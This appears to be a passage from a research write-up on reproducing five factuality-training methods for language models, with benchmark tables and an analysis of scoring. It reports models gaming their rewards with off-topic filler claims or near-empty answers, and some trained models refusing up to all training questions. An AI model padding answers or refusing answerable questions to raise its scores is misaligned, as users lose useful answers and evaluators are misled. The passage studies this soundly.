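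*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first estimates what the model knows by having it answer each training question six times. The model "has knowledge" if at least one answer matches the known one, and it is "honest" if all six have the same meaning. Only the knowledge test, which the paper calls consistency, needs an answer key, so six wrong answers with the same meaning still count as honest.

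FAITH puts this estimate into the prompt in words. The reward is 1 for matching the known answer, plus a bonus or penalty of 1 or 2 points that depends on the estimated state. In the published formula, the bonus or penalty is the same for every answer to a question, so it can't reward a refusal more than a guess. A refusal also never earns the point for matching the known answer. At test time, a separate model predicts the state from the question alone, and another model revises the answer using Wikipedia passages.

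### Results in the original setups

FLAME's developers had not released their code, so Amatya and colleagues rebuilt its training of Llama-2-70B from the paper's description. The win rates are against the model trained with standard supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

| Llama-2-70B | Biography FActScore: published | Reproduced | AlpacaEval win rate: published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard supervised fine-tuning | 44.7 | 53.9 | 27.1 | 26.1 |
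| Standard, with DPO | 42.3 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| FLAME's supervised fine-tuning | 49.5 | 54.6 | 29.1 | 19.3 |
| Full FLAME | 47.9 | 54.2 | 51.2 | 37.7 |

All four models scored higher on biographies than in the original paper, with full FLAME at 54.2 instead of 47.9. But FLAME's lead over standard training with DPO shrank from 5.6 to 2.6 points, and its lead over standard supervised fine-tuning alone from 3.2 to 0.3.

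The finding that FLAME improves accuracy without reducing helpfulness did not reproduce. Its win rate was 37.7 percent, compared with the published 51.2. Part of the gap appeared before preference training, when FLAME's supervised model won only 19.3 percent of comparisons and the standard one won 26.1. The reproduction's supervised training left out judging examples that the original had mixed in. The reproduction also used substitute reward models and a newer AlpacaEval judge, and a single run can't separate the effects of these differences.

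The released FactAlign checkpoint beat its starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by 2.7 points of $F_1@100$ on 190 prompts (95 percent interval 1.3 to 4.2). It made 19 percent fewer unsupported claims and 6 percent more supported ones. It didn't write more claims overall, whereas Gemma-2B in the original paper did.

When Amatya and colleagues trained Gemma-2B themselves, its score fell by 2.6 points instead of rising by 24.8. They had left out the general preference data that FactAlign mixes with its factuality data. Huang and Chen had already found in a one-round ablation that FactAlign depends on this general data. The score went from 61.7 to 61.3 with the factuality data alone, to 68.9 with the general data alone, and to 77.1 with both. Without the general data, the model often repeated itself.

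KnowRL's result depended on the learning rate and the initial supervised stage. The released configuration had a learning rate ten times the one in the paper. With that rate, or without the supervised stage, the model ended up refusing 97 to 100 percent of the training questions. A run with the paper's learning rate and the supervised stage refused only 0.2 percent.

The released KnowRL checkpoint reproduced a published gain on SimpleQA, where accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.0 to 5.7 percent. But the model declined 93 percent of the 500 questions, up from 10 percent before training. It attempted only 35 and got two right, while the original model got nine right. The 93 percent refusal rate is more than twice the 40.7 percent that Ren and colleagues report for the same kind of model.

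The FactGRPO run was too short to be a fair test of the method. It had 400 updates, about a tenth of the published number, and trained a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) instead of the whole model. Biography precision rose from 35.8 to 36.9 percent, while the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. In the published results, precision rose from 25.9 to 47.1 percent. The reward barely changed during the run, and Amatya and colleagues had predicted a gain much smaller than the published one before they evaluated the model.

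The reproduction of FAITH included the stages through reinforcement learning but not the final revision step. Reinforcement learning covered only a fifth of one pass through the data and added 0.33 points of precision on questions the model supposedly knew, compared with 1.20 in the original. As one would expect from the reward formula, the model almost never declined to answer, although the estimator classed 17 to 56 percent of the questions as unknown, depending on the test set.

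### One model and one benchmark

Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training a LoRA adapter for each. GPT-4o graded short answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and all 817 TruthfulQA questions. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| Training | SimpleQA: right | Wrong | Declined | TruthfulQA: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 15.4 | 81.2 | 41.6 |
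| FLAME | 3.2 | 11.7 | 85.1 | 42.4 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 15.5 | 81.3 | 43.5 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 14.6 | 82.2 | 40.3 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 53.4 | 41.4 | 23.1 |
| FAITH | 4.9 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 17.0 |

FLAME, FactAlign and KnowRL had little effect. Models trained with FactGRPO and FAITH answered slightly more SimpleQA questions correctly, but only because they guessed far more often. FactGRPO added 18 right answers and 380 wrong ones per thousand questions. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO lowered accuracy by about 18 points and FAITH by about 25.

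For long answers, the benchmark used 495 biography prompts and 253 fact-seeking prompts from AlpacaEval. VeriScore checked each claim against ten web search results. It gives credit for any supported claim, even one that doesn't address the prompt, so a language model labelled those off-topic claims and the filtered scores give no credit for them. The table covers the prompts on which all the models could be compared. $F_1$ uses $K = 20$ for biographies and $K = 19$ for AlpacaEval.

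| Training | Biographies: claims | Precision | Filtered precision | Filtered $F_1$ | AlpacaEval: precision | Filtered precision | Filtered $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 32.5 | 61.8 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 32.4 | 62.1 | 50.0 | 49.2 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 32.6 | 59.8 | 48.4 | 47.8 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 29.1 | 58.2 | 47.1 | 50.0 |
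| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 34.2 | 62.4 | 47.1 | 48.9 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 3.6 | 10.1 | 9.7 | 1.2 |

Only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant. One was FAITH's gain in filtered precision on biographies, where its answers contained less than one claim on average. The other was FactGRPO's 1.7-point gain in filtered $F_1$ on biographies, which was no longer significant when $K$ rose from 20 to 23.

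Offline and on-policy training led to similar results. For the four methods that include supervised fine-tuning, the DPO or reinforcement learning that followed changed short-answer accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and long-answer precision and $F_1$ by less than three points. FactGRPO's and FAITH's large losses on TruthfulQA had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning.

### Filler claims, one-word answers and abstention

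A filler claim is true but doesn't address the prompt. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a FactGRPO model replied that it had no information on him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named some famous designers. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term, $S/(1+T)$. If the model had stopped after saying it had no information, the answer would have contained no claims and scored zero on that term.

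That answer came from a first run without the relevance term. The full reward adds at most 0.1 for relevance, which can't offset a difference of 0.93. In the run with the full reward, biographies with more filler also earned higher rewards.

The reward clearly favours filler, but it's less clear that training taught the model to write more of it. Filler appeared in 36 percent of FactGRPO's biographies and in up to 46 percent of those from the other methods with long answers. The training run was short, so the policy may not have had enough time to exploit the reward. The AlpacaEval results are more suggestive of an effect from training. Filtering lowered FactGRPO's precision there by 15 points, the most of any model. It had the highest precision before filtering and afterwards tied for the lowest among the models with long answers.

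FAITH's training answers were all short, such as a name or a date. The original model's biographies averaged 274 words, but after supervised fine-tuning on those answers, its biographies averaged three words. Reinforcement learning didn't lengthen them.

FAITH's precision on the AlpacaEval prompts was only 10.1 percent because an answer without any claims gets a score of zero. Leaving out these empty answers would raise its precision to 78.1 percent, far above that of every other method.

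Abstention can distort short-answer scores in a similar way. After FLAME training, accuracy on the SimpleQA questions the model attempted rose from 18.1 to 21.5 percent, but the number of right answers fell from 34 to 32 because the model declined 39 more questions. Declining instead of guessing wrongly helps the user, but it doesn't mean the model can state more facts correctly.

Amatya and colleagues also scored the models' answers with each method's reward, leaving out FAITH's answers because they were so short. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers higher than FLAME's own. FactGRPO's reward scored FactGRPO's answers much higher than the others, but only because all the others failed its format check.

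### How the measurement affects the scores

The biography scores depended heavily on the evidence given to the verifier. When the verifier used the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision fell from 35.1 to 14.0 percent. Precision fell by about 20 points for every method with long answers. The article supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web results had supported.

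The ranking also depended on the evidence source. FLAME and FactGRPO were slightly less precise than the untrained model with web evidence but more precise with Wikipedia, where FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. A study using only Wikipedia would therefore have reported that FactGRPO improved precision.

Using Wikipedia doesn't always have this effect. When Amatya and colleagues retested the released FactAlign checkpoint with a search over all of Wikipedia, it gained 3.1 points, compared with 2.7 using web search. The biography test searched only one article per person, in 25-word extracts, so some of the missing support may have been elsewhere in Wikipedia or in passages the search didn't find.

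*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on scientific text and also found that the evidence source matters. Overall, the models were no more factual than they had been before fine-tuning.

Grading TruthfulQA with the open model gpt-oss-120b instead of GPT-4o changed up to a third of the labels and raised the untrained model's measured accuracy from 41.6 to 46.6 percent. This increase is larger than any method's gain but much smaller than FactGRPO's and FAITH's losses, which appeared with both graders.

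When VeriScore processed the same answers twice, it extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them. Scores also depend on the choice of $K$. In an earlier scoring pass, the untrained model's biographies had an $F_1$ of 0.442 with $K = 5$ and 0.331 with $K = 29$. Absolute scores from two papers are therefore hard to compare, even if both are called $F_1@K$.

To check the verifier, two of the paper's authors independently labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. They agreed on 78 percent of the claims that both rated for web support. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected.

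If those rates held for all the biographies, the untrained model's true precision would be about 57 percent instead of 35. The differences between methods would shrink by more than a third, but the methods' ranking would stay the same if the verifier's errors were equally common for each. FactGRPO trains on the same kind of verdicts, so perhaps a third of the claims that count against an answer in training are true.

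The relevance labels had a similar weakness. For all the models with long answers, filtering cut precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on the AlpacaEval prompts. But human labels agreed with the filter on 99 percent of the claims it kept and only 55 percent of those it removed, so the true effect of filler is probably smaller than these drops.

### How far the results reach

The shared benchmark used one model with eight billion parameters, four English datasets and one training run per method. It can't show how much the results would vary between runs, or whether larger models or longer training would improve them. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, which may have left less room for improvement. Tian and colleagues also found much smaller gains when they started from a chat model.

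One change in the reproduction went against FLAME's main lesson, that the policy should learn from its own answers. For the shared benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on answers that Llama-2-70B had written for the earlier reproduction, so FLAME's weak result is not a fair test of its design. FactGRPO's training was short, so the reproduction neither confirms nor refutes its published gain, though Luo and colleagues had also found almost no gain in precision from a similar reward on a Llama model of the same size.

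Amatya and colleagues wrote to the developers of all five methods about differences between the papers and the released code. By the time their paper appeared, only FAITH's developers had replied. They supplied the training data for the revision step but had lost its settings for Llama-3.

*Stick to What You Know* (2026) also compares methods under a single setup, but these methods aim to keep unfamiliar facts out of supervised fine-tuning. It treats preference training as a separate, complementary approach.

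The closest recent evidence on the Stanford method comes from Ren and colleagues, who used a version of its FActScore training as a baseline. On SimpleQA, wrong answers from the reasoning model Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview fell from 76.3 to 43.3 percent, but its right answers also fell, from seven to one out of 300. Wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 78.0 to 59.7 percent with one answer per question and no random sampling. With five randomly sampled answers per question, the average fell only from 62.5 to 61.7 percent.
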